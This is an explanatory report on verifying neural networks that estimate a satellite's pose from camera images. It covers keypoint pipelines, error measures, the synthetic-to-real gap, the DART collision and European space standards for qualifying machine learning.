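# Verifying neural networks that estimate a satellite's position and orientation from images

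## How a camera and a neural network estimate a satellite's pose

Spacecraft pose estimation means working out from sensor data where another satellite is and which way it faces. The spacecraft carrying the sensor is called the servicer, and the satellite it approaches is called the target. The target's pose is described by six numbers, three for its position relative to the servicer's camera and three for its orientation. A servicer sent to inspect, refuel or repair a satellite, or to pull a dead one out of orbit, needs new pose estimates throughout the approach because its guidance software uses them to steer.

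Some targets have aids that make pose estimation straightforward, such as infrared dots around a docking port or telemetry shared over a stable link (Church and Nikolian, 2026, *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*). A non-cooperative target has no such aids, either because it has failed or because it wasn't designed to be visited. Its shape may still be known. Church and Nikolian assume that they know the target's geometry and the 3D positions of chosen points on it, and the methods described here generally need at least that much. Estimating the pose of debris of unknown shape is a different and harder problem.

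Pose estimation is also used only in the last part of an approach. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the servicer tracks only the target's direction from kilometres away, then begins estimating its pose once the target is close enough for the camera to resolve its shape.

### Why a single camera

The main alternative is lidar, which scans the target with a laser and measures the distance to points on its surface. *RVS® 3000-X LIDAR* (Kroßner, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two Mission Extension Vehicles, which performed the first servicing of satellites in geostationary orbit in 2020 and 2021, were guided by a lidar that estimated pose from a model of the target.

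Lidar is also heavy. Church and Nikolian cite a specification of 12.4 to 15.3 kg and roughly 71 W for the lidar used on the first of those missions. Its manufacturer, Jena-Optronik, also makes a rendezvous camera, which *GNC Sensors for In Orbit Servicing* (2021) lists at no more than 1.2 kg and 1 W for the optical head, plus a controller of up to 4.3 kg. A small satellite may have no room for the lidar, and a larger one can carry spare cameras for the same mass. Two cameras side by side could measure distance by triangulation, but only if they are far enough apart, which small spacecraft rarely allow.

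Running the network uses part of the power that a camera saves, so a camera-based system needs more than the 1 W its optical head draws. Church and Nikolian ran a large pose network on a small embedded computer, and the whole board drew 32 W at 134 milliseconds per pass, or 10.8 W at 420 milliseconds. Smaller networks need less power.

A single camera depends on external lighting and cannot measure range directly. *Illumination-Robust Localization around Unknown Space Objects using Multispectral Image Fusion* (2025) notes that an ordinary camera cannot reliably track a target through moving shadows or an eclipse, while a lidar provides its own light. Because a single camera supplies only bearing information, as *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025) notes, the distance has to be calculated from geometry.

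### From a point on the satellite to a pixel

Pick a physical point on the target, such as a corner of its body. One equation predicts where that point will appear in the image. In the notation of Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, it is

y = π(RY + t)

Y is the point's position in metres, in a coordinate frame fixed to the target. The rotation matrix R converts directions from the target's frame to the camera's frame, and t is the position of the target's origin in the camera's frame. The sum RY + t is the point's position in the camera's frame, and the camera's perspective projection π maps it to the pixel location y. R and t together are the pose. R has nine entries but only three degrees of freedom, and software often stores it as a unit quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares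 sum to 1.

The projection π maps a point at (a, b, c) in the camera's frame, where c is the depth along the line of sight, to the pixel (f·a/c + u₀, f·b/c + v₀). Here f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. Engineers measure f, u₀ and v₀ beforehand by calibrating the camera.

A single camera measures a satellite's sideways position more accurately than its range, mostly because of the division by depth. *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (Sharma and D'Amico, 2019) uses a camera with a 17.6 mm lens and pixels 5.86 micrometres wide, which makes f about 3,000 pixels. A body 1 m across at a range of 10 m then spans 3,000 × 1 / 10 = 300 pixels. If the software measures 301 pixels instead, it infers a range of 3,000 × 1 / 301 = 9.967 m, about 3 cm too short. If it gets the width right but places the whole body one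 pixel too far to the left, the sideways error is 10 / 3,000 m, or about 3 mm.

The range error in this example is thus ten times the sideways error, and the ratio grows with distance. The range error per pixel grows with the square of the range. At 40 m the same body spans 75 pixels, and measuring that span one pixel too long shifts the range estimate by more than half a metre, while a one-pixel sideways error is only 13 mm. Sharma and D'Amico's results show the same pattern, with a mean error along the line of sight more than ten times the error across it.

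The equation also implies that an image alone cannot distinguish a small satellite nearby from a large one far away, because doubling every length on the target and its distance from the camera leaves each pixel location unchanged. The 3D model resolves this ambiguity by supplying the satellite's true size. If the model is 1% too large, the estimated range will be 1% too long.

### The keypoint pipeline

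Before deep learning, engineers wrote software that detected edges, lines and corners in the image and matched them to the 3D model. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues, 2023) reports that these features were unreliable under the harsh and changing light of orbit. The approach that largely replaced this software still matches features to the 3D model, but uses a neural network to find them. A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, which are tuned by training on labelled examples. Two teams independently arrived at the same three-step design for this approach in a 2019 competition organised by Stanford University and the European Space Agency.

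The pipeline starts by finding the target and cropping the image around it, which preserves detail that would be lost if the software shrank the full frame to fit the network. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition's images as 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, with the target in the rendered ones between 3 and 40.5 m away. Many standard networks take inputs of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the full frame to a width of 224 pixels would reduce a 1 m body at 40 m from about 75 pixels across to about 9. The crop can come from a separate detection network or from the navigation software's running estimate of where the target should be.

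Detection can fail by itself. In Sharma and D'Amico's early system, the detector tended to lose targets in eclipse and targets closer than about 5 m, where the edge of the frame began to cut off part of the body. Published accuracy figures can leave out such failures. Church and Nikolian, following Park and D'Amico's protocol, cropped their test images using the target's true location, so their figures measure the pipeline's accuracy when detection is perfect.

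Next, a network locates the keypoints, which are physical points on the target, chosen in advance, whose 3D positions the engineers know. Tango, the small satellite that appears in much of this research, usually has 11 keypoints, mostly corners of the body and tips of antennas. The positions normally come from the manufacturer's 3D model. The 2019 organisers did not release one, so seven teams reconstructed 8 to 11 keypoints from 10 to 20 hand-picked images with known poses.

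For each keypoint the network outputs a heatmap, a grid laid over the crop with high values where the keypoint probably lies. During training the correct answer is a small bell-shaped bump centred on the true location. In use, the software takes the peak of each heatmap as the keypoint's position. Church and Nikolian's network turns a crop of 448 by 448 pixels into heatmaps of 112 by 112, so one heatmap cell covers a square of four by four pixels. (Some networks skip the heatmap and output the keypoint coordinates as plain numbers.)

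A sharp peak in a heatmap suggests a confident prediction, and a broad smear suggests an uncertain one. Park and D'Amico convert this spread into an uncertainty estimate for the later stages to use. However, Chenni and colleagues point out that a network's confidence scores are not calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. They add that the scores may mislead most on real images, where errors are most likely.

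The last step is Perspective-n-Point, or PnP, the calculation that recovers the pose from the keypoints. Call the detected pixel location of the k-th keypoint q_k and its known 3D position Y_k. PnP searches for the R and t that bring the predicted pixels as close as possible to the detected ones, typically by minimising

Σ_k ‖q_k − π(RY_k + t)‖²

The pose has six unknowns, and each keypoint supplies two equations, one per image axis. Three keypoints are therefore enough to narrow the pose down to a few candidates. Eleven keypoints supply 22 equations, and the surplus lets the software detect misplaced keypoints. A common procedure, RANSAC, solves for the pose from a few randomly chosen keypoints and counts how many of the others agree with the result. It repeats this many times and discards the keypoints that do not fit the best solution. A final optimisation then refines the pose.

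PnP does not catch every keypoint error. If the target is nearly symmetric and the network mistakes every corner for its mirror-image counterpart, the keypoints all fit a single pose that is badly wrong. Researchers call such a large orientation error a flip, and Church and Nikolian count any rotation error above 30 degrees as one. PnP can also produce a wildly wrong position from a few noisy keypoints. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) reports enough of these outliers on laboratory images that it counts them separately and leaves them out of the average position error.

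The estimated pose, or the keypoints themselves, usually go to a navigation filter, which combines successive measurements with a model of how the two spacecraft move. The filter's update rate determines how quickly each image must be processed. Park and D'Amico use as their reference a small-satellite mission launched in 2022, whose navigation system for close operations ran at 0.5 Hz. That rate leaves two seconds per image for all the steps from cropping to the final estimate.

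### Networks that output the pose directly

The other approach uses a single network that takes the image and outputs the pose directly. In the simplest version, the output is seven numbers, three for position and four for the orientation quaternion. The designers need only images labelled with the correct pose, not keypoints or a 3D model.

Orientation is awkward to estimate because a quaternion q and its negative −q describe the same orientation, so a training procedure that compares the four numbers one by one can penalise a correct answer. Several designs therefore treat orientation as a classification problem. Sharma and D'Amico's network picked the five best matches from 1,000 preset orientations and averaged them, using weights it also supplied.

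*Spacecraft Pose Tracking via Kinematic Prediction and Selective Event Correction* (2026) still lists these two approaches as the main routes to pose from a single camera, and notes that keypoint pipelines keep an explicit link to the known geometry. Pauly and colleagues observe that a direct network learns the camera's properties during training, so changing the lens requires retraining the whole network, whereas engineers can adjust a keypoint pipeline for the new lens in the PnP step. A keypoint pipeline also produces intermediate results that an engineer can inspect to see which corner the network misplaced, while a direct network outputs only the pose.

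Published accuracy results also favour keypoint methods, though the best-known comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. Kisantal and colleagues reported mean orientation errors of 1.31 degrees for keypoint methods and 9.76 degrees for direct ones among the leading entries of 2019. Their results table shows that the keypoint figure averages only three entries, one of them the organisers' own baseline. The best direct entry beat that baseline, and a keypoint entry just outside the comparison had a mean error of almost 36 degrees.

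More recent results also favor keypoint systems, by a wider margin. Church and Nikolian list three recent direct networks with mean rotation errors above 11 degrees on laboratory images, while their own best keypoint system stayed below 2 degrees. The groups used different training procedures and cropping, so this is not a controlled comparison either, but cropping alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Motion Aware ViT-based Framework for Monocular 6-DoF Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) describes keypoint pipelines as the dominant approach, and most of the evidence on whether pose networks can be trusted concerns them.

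### How researchers measure the error

Kisantal and colleagues define the four measures that recur in the literature. The true position and orientation are t and q, and their estimates are t̂ and q̂.

- The translation error is the distance between the estimated and the true position, e_t = ‖t − t̂‖, in metres.
- The normalised translation error divides that distance by the true range, e_t / ‖t‖. It penalises the same error more heavily when the target is close.
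- The rotation error is the angle of the single turn that would bring the estimated orientation into line with the true one, e_q = 2·arccos(|⟨q̂, q⟩|). The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two quaternions, and the absolute value takes care of the fact that q and −q mean the same thing.
- The pose score adds the normalised translation error to the rotation error. The angle enters in radians, as *Satellite Pose Estimation with Deep Landmark Regression and Nonlinear Pose Refinement* (2019), the account of the winning entry, makes explicit. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

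In an invented example, the target sits 10 m straight ahead of the camera, at (0, 0, 10) m, and the pipeline returns (0.03, 0.04, 10.12) m with an orientation that is off by 2 degrees. The translation error is √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.12²) = 0.13 m, and dividing by the range of 10 m gives 0.013. The orientation error is 0.035 radians, so the pose score is 0.013 + 0.035 = 0.048.

An estimate with a rotation error of half a degree and a translation error of 0.39 m would get the same score. These are very different mistakes for a servicer about to make contact, so a combined score is better suited to ranking competition entries than to deciding whether a system is safe to use.

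Mean errors can also be misleading. If a network is off by 1 degree on 999 images and by 180 degrees on one, its mean error is 1.18 degrees, which looks harmless. By contrast, in some of Church and Nikolian's runs, a single physically impossible PnP solution, wrong by 500 m or more, dominated the mean translation error over thousands of images. A results table should therefore list the share of flips in its own column.

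### Why the training images are rendered

A pose network needs tens of thousands of training images, each labelled with the correct pose. Few such images come from orbit, because satellites rarely approach each other closely, and somebody has to establish the true pose in every frame that a camera does record. Computer graphics solves both problems, because software draws the satellite in a chosen pose, and that pose is the exact label. Park and D'Amico used about 60,000 rendered images of the satellite Tango from the SPEED+ dataset, but only 25 labelled images of it in space.

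Rendered images differ from real photographs. Chenni and colleagues say that rendering does not fully capture surface textures and complex lighting effects. Park and D'Amico add that real images from orbit have noise and harsh contrast, and that both the camera and the target age in ways that are hard to model before a mission.

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a network was trained or calibrated on and the images it receives in use. Researchers call the difference between rendered images and camera images the synthetic-to-real gap, and they also use that term for the resulting loss of accuracy.

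Developers can narrow the gap during training in two broad ways. The first is to include unlabelled real images, which helped the 2021 competition winners, but Park and D'Amico point out that a mission has no images of its target in orbit until it arrives. The second is to randomise the brightness, blur, noise and surface texture of the rendered images so widely that a real image looks like another variation. Park and D'Amico rely on this second method, which needs no real images, but they acknowledge that it makes it hard to give any assurance about performance on the images the spacecraft will take.

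Laboratories test for the gap before launch by photographing a mock-up of the target under lamps that imitate sunlight and light reflected from the Earth. These photographs, called hardware-in-the-loop images, come from a real camera, but the mock-up is usually cheap and its surfaces reflect light differently from the actual satellite's, so some of the gap remains.

### Verification and validation

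Engineers who have to approve such a system distinguish verification, which is checking whether it meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it serves its intended use.

Suppose the specification requires a rotation error below 5 degrees on 99% of rendered images at ranges from 5 to 40 m. A team can verify this in an afternoon by running the network on a fresh set of renderings. Whether a servicer with that network can safely approach the real satellite is a question of validation, and the test provides little evidence about it. Because the specification covers only rendered images, a network could meet it and still fail in orbit. Rewriting the specification to cover images from orbit would fix this, but nobody has enough labelled images from orbit to check whether a network meets it.

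"Validation" means something different in machine learning than in engineering. A "validation set" is a batch of images that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of the network. SPEED+ uses 80% of its rendered images for training and 20% for validation. Both parts come from the same renderer and show the same model of the same satellite, so a high score on the validation images is little evidence of validation in the engineering sense.

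## How a wrong pose estimate can cause a collision

The accuracy a pose estimate needs depends on how the servicer is using it. A kilometre from the target, a servicer can follow a path that will miss the target even if every instrument fails. A few metres away, there may be no such path, and the guidance software steers by the latest pose estimate.

### The phases of an approach

Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues (2025), in *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets*, describe the planned approach of ClearSpace-1 to VESPA, a payload adapter launched on a Vega rocket in 2013. ClearSpace-1 is a European mission to capture this piece of debris and remove it from orbit. The researchers intend the general scheme to work for other servicing and debris-removal missions, with different distances.

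More than 1 km from the target, the servicer drifts towards it along a wide spiral that never crosses the target's line of travel. A narrow-angle camera measures the direction to the target. Guidance at this stage uses only the target's relative position, not its orientation.

Ground controllers then decide whether the servicer may enter the approach zone, a sphere of 1 km radius around the target. Inside it, the servicer circles the target to inspect it, and a radar adds distance measurements. These loops are passively safe, so even if the servicer loses all control, its natural motion keeps it clear of the target for at least as long as the designers planned. The designers also add margin for navigation errors, and the inspection can be aborted at any point.

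In the final approach, the servicer uses its thrusters to reach a holding point where the lighting suits its wide-angle camera, and the software makes its first estimate of the full pose there. Before the servicer goes any closer, ground teams check how well it holds its position and orientation, how uncertain the navigation filter's estimates are, and how often the software finds the pose and keeps track of it. Nobody knows the true pose in flight, so these checks rely mostly on the estimates themselves, and an estimate that is wrong but steady might pass.

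The next boundary is the keep-out zone, a sphere of 6 m radius in which a collision could occur. Vasconcelos and colleagues set this radius by adding the largest radii of the two spacecraft, which total 4 m, and increasing the sum by 50%, which leaves a 2 m margin at the boundary. Inside the zone, the servicer has to control both position and orientation and stay within an approach corridor. If it strays a little, it cancels the approach and retreats to a holding point. If it strays further, or strays at all when it is very close, it aborts with a more aggressive burn onto a path away from the target. If the software steers by a pose estimate and uses the same estimate to check where the servicer is relative to the corridor and the target, a large error could hide a real departure from the corridor.

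The spacecraft itself makes the final decision to capture, after confirming that pose estimation and control are working and that it is inside the corridor. It then passes the point of no return and can no longer abort, so any later error has to be small enough for the capture mechanism to absorb. Wolahan (2018), in design principles for the European Space Agency, lists bad illumination during capture as a hazard that could lead to a collision, disable either spacecraft or create debris. The ClearSpace-1 plan schedules the capture for a period with a high Sun angle and short eclipses.

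### From a wrong pose to a wrong thruster command

On each cycle, the navigation filter updates its estimate of the servicer's position, the guidance software compares that estimate with the planned position, and the controller fires thrusters to remove the difference. Because the controller relies on the estimate, even a well-tuned controller will move the servicer to the wrong place if the estimate is wrong.

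Suppose the servicer is meant to hold at 10 m, and the pipeline overestimates range by 1%. When the servicer is at exactly 10 m, the estimate is 10.1 m, so the controller moves it forward about 10 cm. It stops at about 9.9 m, where the estimated range is 10 m. This error becomes less serious as the servicer gets closer, because 1% of 1 m is only 1 cm.

Orientation errors don't shrink in this way. If the estimated orientation is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance d from the target's centre appears to move by up to

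2d·sin(θ/2)

If the docking point is 2 m from the satellite's centre, an orientation error of 3 degrees shifts its estimated position by 10 cm, whatever the range. An error of 30 degrees, the threshold for a flip, shifts it by about 1 m. A flip of 180 degrees shifts it by 4 m, to the opposite side of the satellite. These are the largest possible shifts for each angle. If the error is a rotation about the line from the centre through the docking point, the estimated point stays in the right place, but the gripper arrives at the wrong angle. A flip also misplaces the parts that the servicer has to avoid, such as antennas and solar panels.

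The effect is larger still if the servicer has to line up with the docking point from a distance. At 10 m from the target's centre, an orientation error of 3 degrees shifts the line of approach by 52 cm, and the controller will move the servicer sideways to follow it.

A wrong thruster command can do damage without contact. *Safety in Mission and System Design for In-Orbit Servicing* (Comellini, Casu and colleagues, 2024), a presentation by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, describes how a servicer's exhaust can push on the target, heat it and contaminate its surfaces and sensors. The push may start the target tumbling. If a servicer overestimates the range and brakes late, it will fire its thrusters closer to the target than its designers intended.

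### Why the type of error matters

Two networks with the same average error can pose very different risks, depending on how the errors are spread over time.

A bias is an error that stays the same from one image to the next, so the filter cannot average it away. An inaccurate 3D model can cause one, and Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026) point out in *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* that no reliable model exists for some old or damaged target spacecraft. Whether a small bias matters depends on the hardware. A gripper may tolerate an error of 2 cm, but with an error of 20 cm it may miss the target or strike it.

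Random noise is easier to handle because the filter averages over many images. The remaining noise makes the thrusters fire back and forth, which wastes fuel. It also affects the speed estimate, which the filter calculates from changes in position. If two position estimates taken two seconds apart are off by 5 cm in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them alone is wrong by 5 cm per second. That error can be as large as the closing speed in a slow final approach.

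A single flip between good estimates is a large error, but it may do little harm in flight. A satellite doesn't normally turn over in the two seconds between images, so a filter can reject the estimate as impossible. The filter can't do this if the flip is in the first estimate, because it has no earlier pose to compare it with.

A run of consistent wrong poses is much more dangerous than a single one. Successive images show nearly the same view in nearly the same light, so if a shadow misleads the network once, it will probably do so again in the next image. Such errors are plausible because rendered lighting differs from real lighting. If the wrong poses agree with each other, the filter settles on them and its calculated uncertainty falls. The result is a silent failure, a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Any abort logic that depends on the filter will then treat the approach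 as normal.

A missing output is at least easy to detect. The filter can predict the pose from the last known motion for a while, though with growing uncertainty. If the estimates do not resume, the servicer can retreat, unless it has passed the point of no return.

A late output may have been correct when the camera took the picture, but it is out of date by the time the thrusters fire. At a closing speed of 5 cm per second, a delay of two seconds produces a range error of 10 cm. If the target is also tumbling at 1.5 degrees per second, the same delay produces an orientation error of 3 degrees, which moves the docking point in the earlier example by another 10 cm. Software can correct for a delay if each image carries an accurate time stamp, so unexpected delays are the main worry.

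### The DART collision

In April 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) collided with MUBLCOM, the satellite it was meant to manoeuvre around. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* is the public summary of the investigation. DART navigated by GPS and then, at close range, by a laser sensor that picked up reflections from devices mounted on MUBLCOM. It did not use a neural network. MUBLCOM was a working satellite with its own GPS receiver.

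DART's trouble began with its main GPS receiver, which reported a velocity that was off by about 0.6 m per second. Whenever the software's estimated position drifted too far from the measured one, the software reset itself and started again from the faulty velocity, so the estimate drifted again. This cycle repeated about every three minutes throughout the mission. The engineers had also made a late change to the software that gave too much weight to its own predictions relative to the measurements. The investigators found that the original setting would have stopped this cycle.

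The laser sensor could have supplied the correct range, but the software would make full use of it only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere of 6.3 m radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. The sensor continued to supply the direction to MUBLCOM with increasing accuracy, so DART steered straight towards the satellite without a reliable measurement of its distance.

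DART's collision-avoidance function used the same navigation data as its guidance system. The function activated 83 seconds before the impact. At the moment of the collision, DART was closing on its target at 1.5 m per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m per second.

Testing had not revealed the problem because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. The team had analyzed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision-avoidance sensor that is completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

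The DART accident shows that a wrong navigation estimate can be enough to make a spacecraft with working thrusters hit its target, and that a safety function gives little protection if it relies on the same estimate. Both points apply to a servicer that uses a neural network, because they concern what happens after the estimate is made. The testing failure also has a close parallel for pose networks, since tests on rendered images cannot reveal an error that only real lighting would trigger. But the accident doesn't show how often pose networks make mistakes or how long those mistakes last. It also involved a cooperative target and a wrong velocity rather than a misread image.

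### Why people on the ground can do little

DART's controllers noticed irregularities in its navigation before the close approach began, and then saw that it was using far too much fuel. They could not intervene, because its designers had given it no means of receiving commands.

Later designs accept commands, but people still have a limited role at close range. ClearSpace-1's controllers authorise entry into the approach zone and the keep-out zone, and they can order an abort. Passive safety gives them time to do so during the inspection. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that passive safety cannot be guaranteed in the final approach because the distances are too small, so the spacecraft has to rely on automatic fault detection on board.

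A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one ground station for only minutes at a time, and people need time to receive and examine images. At 10 cm per second, a servicer covers the 2 m margin around ClearSpace-1's target in 20 seconds. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) lists safety rules for spacecraft in close proximity, including slowing down as the distance shrinks, which reduces the risk if a fault occurs. It describes the operator as "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the spacecraft and can override it but do not approve each action. A supervisor can override only the errors they notice, and a silent failure gives them little evidence of an error.

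### Who bears the harm

A collision most obviously endangers the two spacecraft involved, although MUBLCOM suffered no significant damage. The impact pushed it into a higher orbit and reset its systems, but it returned to operation.

A worse collision would also affect people who had no part in the mission. Comellini and colleagues define safety for uncrewed missions mainly as not creating debris, which can hit other operators' satellites. Even a collision that doesn't break up a satellite can add to the debris problem, because a damaged satellite may be unable to leave its orbit at the end of its life. If the target is a space station, its crew are also at risk. The European Space Agency (ESA) notes that Europe already has standards for rendezvous with human-rated spacecraft, but that their safety policies and costs often deter commercial operators. ESA has written separate guidelines for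 commercial servicing.

Those guidelines require a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, according to Comellini and colleagues. French space law allows a probability of 1 in 100 per approach, and 5 in 100 over the servicer's lifetime, that the servicer leaves its flight corridor and collides as a result. These limits apply to the whole mission, so a network could make errors more often than that if the filter and the abort logic catch them.

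Comellini and colleagues estimate the collision probability with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. In their example, a collision happens only if critical equipment fails while the two spacecraft are on the same trajectory, and the avoidance manoeuvre fails or comes too late. A network that returns wrong poses while its hardware works correctly doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Their method includes the performance of navigation and control algorithms among its factors, but an analyst must quantify that performance.

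### Servicing and debris-removal missions

Close approaches by servicing spacecraft are still uncommon. Hobbs and colleagues describe Orbital Express, which captured and refuelled a demonstration satellite in 2007. RemoveDEBRIS, launched in 2018, caught test targets with a net and a harpoon, and ELSA-d captured its target magnetically in 2021. The two Mission Extension Vehicles were also operating by then. Park and D'Amico name Astroscale's ADRAS-J and ClearSpace-1 as debris-removal missions that need this kind of navigation. They also note that NASA has cancelled its OSAM servicing missions. ClearSpace-1 was still in development when Vasconcelos and colleagues published their design in January 2025.

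In 2026 NASA tried to save Swift, an ageing space telescope whose orbit was decaying faster than expected. It paid Katalyst Space $30 million to build LINK, a spacecraft with three robotic arms that would grip the telescope and raise its orbit. Swift has no fixtures for the arms to grip. On 3 July, the day of the launch, *Katalyst's LINK On Its Way to Reboost Swift* reported that a Katalyst official called the telescope an "unprepared but cooperative partner".

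About three weeks later, LINK began to spin out of control. *Swift Reboost Mission Encounters Setback* reported that two of the three reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft had stopped working, and that its thrusters were only partly functional. NASA called off the rendezvous. LINK later passed within 12 to 15 km of Swift (Dinner, 2026, *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*), but it never came close enough to test whether it could estimate Swift's pose. By 23 September it was about to re-enter the atmosphere (Smith, 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*). Before the rescue attempt, Katalyst had been planning to launch NEXUS, the first servicing robot in a larger programme, in 2027.

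## What evidence space standards and safety projects ask for

Before a servicer flies, its developers have to show whoever is paying for the mission that the software is fit for the job. Space agencies have an established way to do this for conventional software, but it doesn't work for a trained neural network.

### Why ordinary software qualification does not fit

Engineers qualify conventional flight software by tracing each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code, and then to tests. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a report by the US National Academies (2025), lists code analysis among the basic tools for building safety-critical systems, along with hazard analysis, redundancy and monitoring.

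Suppose the guidance software must command a retreat when the servicer strays more than 50 cm from its corridor. A reviewer can find the line of code that contains this limit, and a tester can try 49 cm and 51 cm. A pose network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer cannot match any one of them to a requirement. Its code runs much the same sequence of simple calculations for every image, so a test with one image may execute nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about the network.

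The requirement is also hard to write. An engineer can require the network to locate the tip of an antenna to within three pixels, but cannot list the pixel values that would show the antenna in every light and from every side. The training images have to serve as that description. If none of them shows the antenna against a bright Earth, the network's behavior in that case is unspecified.

The main European attempt to deal with these problems is the *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards. In the handbook, ECSS concedes that projects cannot verify machine learning for critical applications against its existing software quality requirements, which suit deterministic control algorithms.

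A trained network is deterministic in the sense that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but repeating the training with the same data can produce a different network. Test results therefore apply only to the network the team tested, and a retrained version needs new tests.

Some of the pipeline is still ordinary software, including the PnP solver, which a team can test separately by giving it keypoints with a known pose. However, ECSS counts the processing before and after a network as part of the machine-learning component, since a correct solver still turns wrong keypoints into a wrong pose.

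Two NASA standards for safety-related space software, NASA-STD-8719.13 and NPR 7150.2, also do not account for machine learning, according to the Canadian companies MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs (2025). Civil aviation has gone further, with European bodies introducing a "learning assurance" process for networks, according to de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. ECSS takes several of its definitions from that work.

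### The handbook and its criticality categories

An ECSS standard contains requirements that a customer can write into a contract, while a handbook contains advice. Developers can therefore follow the handbook selectively unless their customer makes parts of it binding. ECSS notes that the space agencies have no finished standard for qualifying AI and that each project has to define its own. ESA's presentation *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook* lists Airbus as convenor of the working group, with members from ESA, the French and German space agencies, ArianeGroup, Spacebel and MathWorks.

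How much evidence a project needs depends largely on the software's criticality category. ECSS bases the category on how bad a failure could be and whether hardware, other software or an operational procedure would prevent the harm. It calls such a safeguard a compensating provision.

| Worst consequence of failure | No compensating provision | With a compensating provision |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B |
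| Critical | B | C |
| Major | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | – |

The handbook covers categories B, C and D, but not A, so whether it applies to a pose network depends on the rest of the spacecraft. The severity scale counts loss of life or loss of a crewed vehicle as catastrophic, and loss of the mission or major damage to another spacecraft as critical. ECSS classes a collision as catastrophic in its own rendezvous example, although the scale would seem to make a collision between two uncrewed satellites only critical. If a network could cause a collision and nothing else could prevent it, the network would be in category A, and the handbook offers no way to qualify it. With a compensating provision, the same network moves to category B.

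If that provision is software, though, it has to be category A itself, so the most demanding qualification work moves from the network to the conventional software that checks it. An operational procedure would avoid this, but ground controllers have little time to act in the last few metres of an approach.

A team could try to argue for a lower category by limiting what the network does. If the servicer uses the network only to inspect the target from a passively safe orbit, a wrong pose would not necessarily cause a collision. This is much harder to argue for the final approach. Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2023) describe the guidance, navigation and control system as highly critical in close-proximity missions.

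### Stating the conditions and qualifying the data

ECSS advises developers to write down the conditions in which the network is meant to work (its operational design domain) and to check that their images cover them, including the worst cases. For a pose network, these conditions would include the range, the direction of the Sun, the background, and the target's tumble rate and state of repair.

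Covering every combination of viewing conditions takes many images. If a team divides the range into six bands, the Sun angle into six and the viewing direction into 100, and treats views with and without the Earth in the background separately, there are 7,200 combinations. The roughly 60,000 rendered images that Park and D'Amico used would provide about eight per combination if spread evenly. Their 25 labelled images from space could cover at most 25 combinations.

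Even a set of images that covers every condition can show some of them inaccurately, for instance if rendered insulation foil looks too smooth. ECSS therefore assesses each source of images differently. The main concern with rendered images is how faithful they are. Laboratory images take a long time to produce and may miss some effects of the space environment. Images from orbit are the most representative, but few exist and their owners may not share them. ECSS expects most projects to mix these sources.

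According to the handbook, developers should also keep a test set, besides the training and validation sets, and use it only once, to evaluate the best version of the network. Altered copies of images may go into the training and validation sets, but not into the test set. For fewer than 10,000 images, ECSS mentions a split of 80%, 10% and 10%, and for more than a million, 98%, 1% and 1%.

ECSS warns that time-ordered data can leak information between these sets. Neighbouring frames in a laboratory recording of one approach are nearly identical, so if a team assigns frames to the sets at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images. Assigning each approach as a whole to one set avoids this problem.

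These rules do little about the synthetic-to-real gap. ECSS asks developers to assess how representative their rendered images are but sets no threshold.

An Airbus-led study, *Training Datasets Generation for Machine Learning* (2024), tried to answer this kind of question for particular datasets. Its lunar-landing case used images from the Chinese Chang'e 3 mission, two laboratories, Airbus's SurRender simulator and generative networks. The study found that SurRender images and those from selected laboratories were adequate for training. Images used for safety evidence have to meet a higher standard, because a network can learn a lot from imperfect images, but a safety test has to include the conditions that make the network fail.

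### Testing the trained network

Average accuracy on the test set can hide a dangerous weakness. A network that flips on 2% of images overall might flip on 0.5% of the well-lit ones and 15.5% of the darkest tenth, and a servicer entering a shadow would receive the dark images one after another. ECSS recommends testing such subsets separately, which it calls slicing.

It also recommends testing robustness, which it defines in two ways. A network is locally robust if similar images produce similar outputs, and globally robust if it still does its job on abnormal or unfamiliar images. A locally robust network can still be wrong, for example if it returns the same mirrored pose with and without added noise. Testers can check both kinds of robustness by adding noise, using images from outside the training distribution, or making small changes designed to cause errors.

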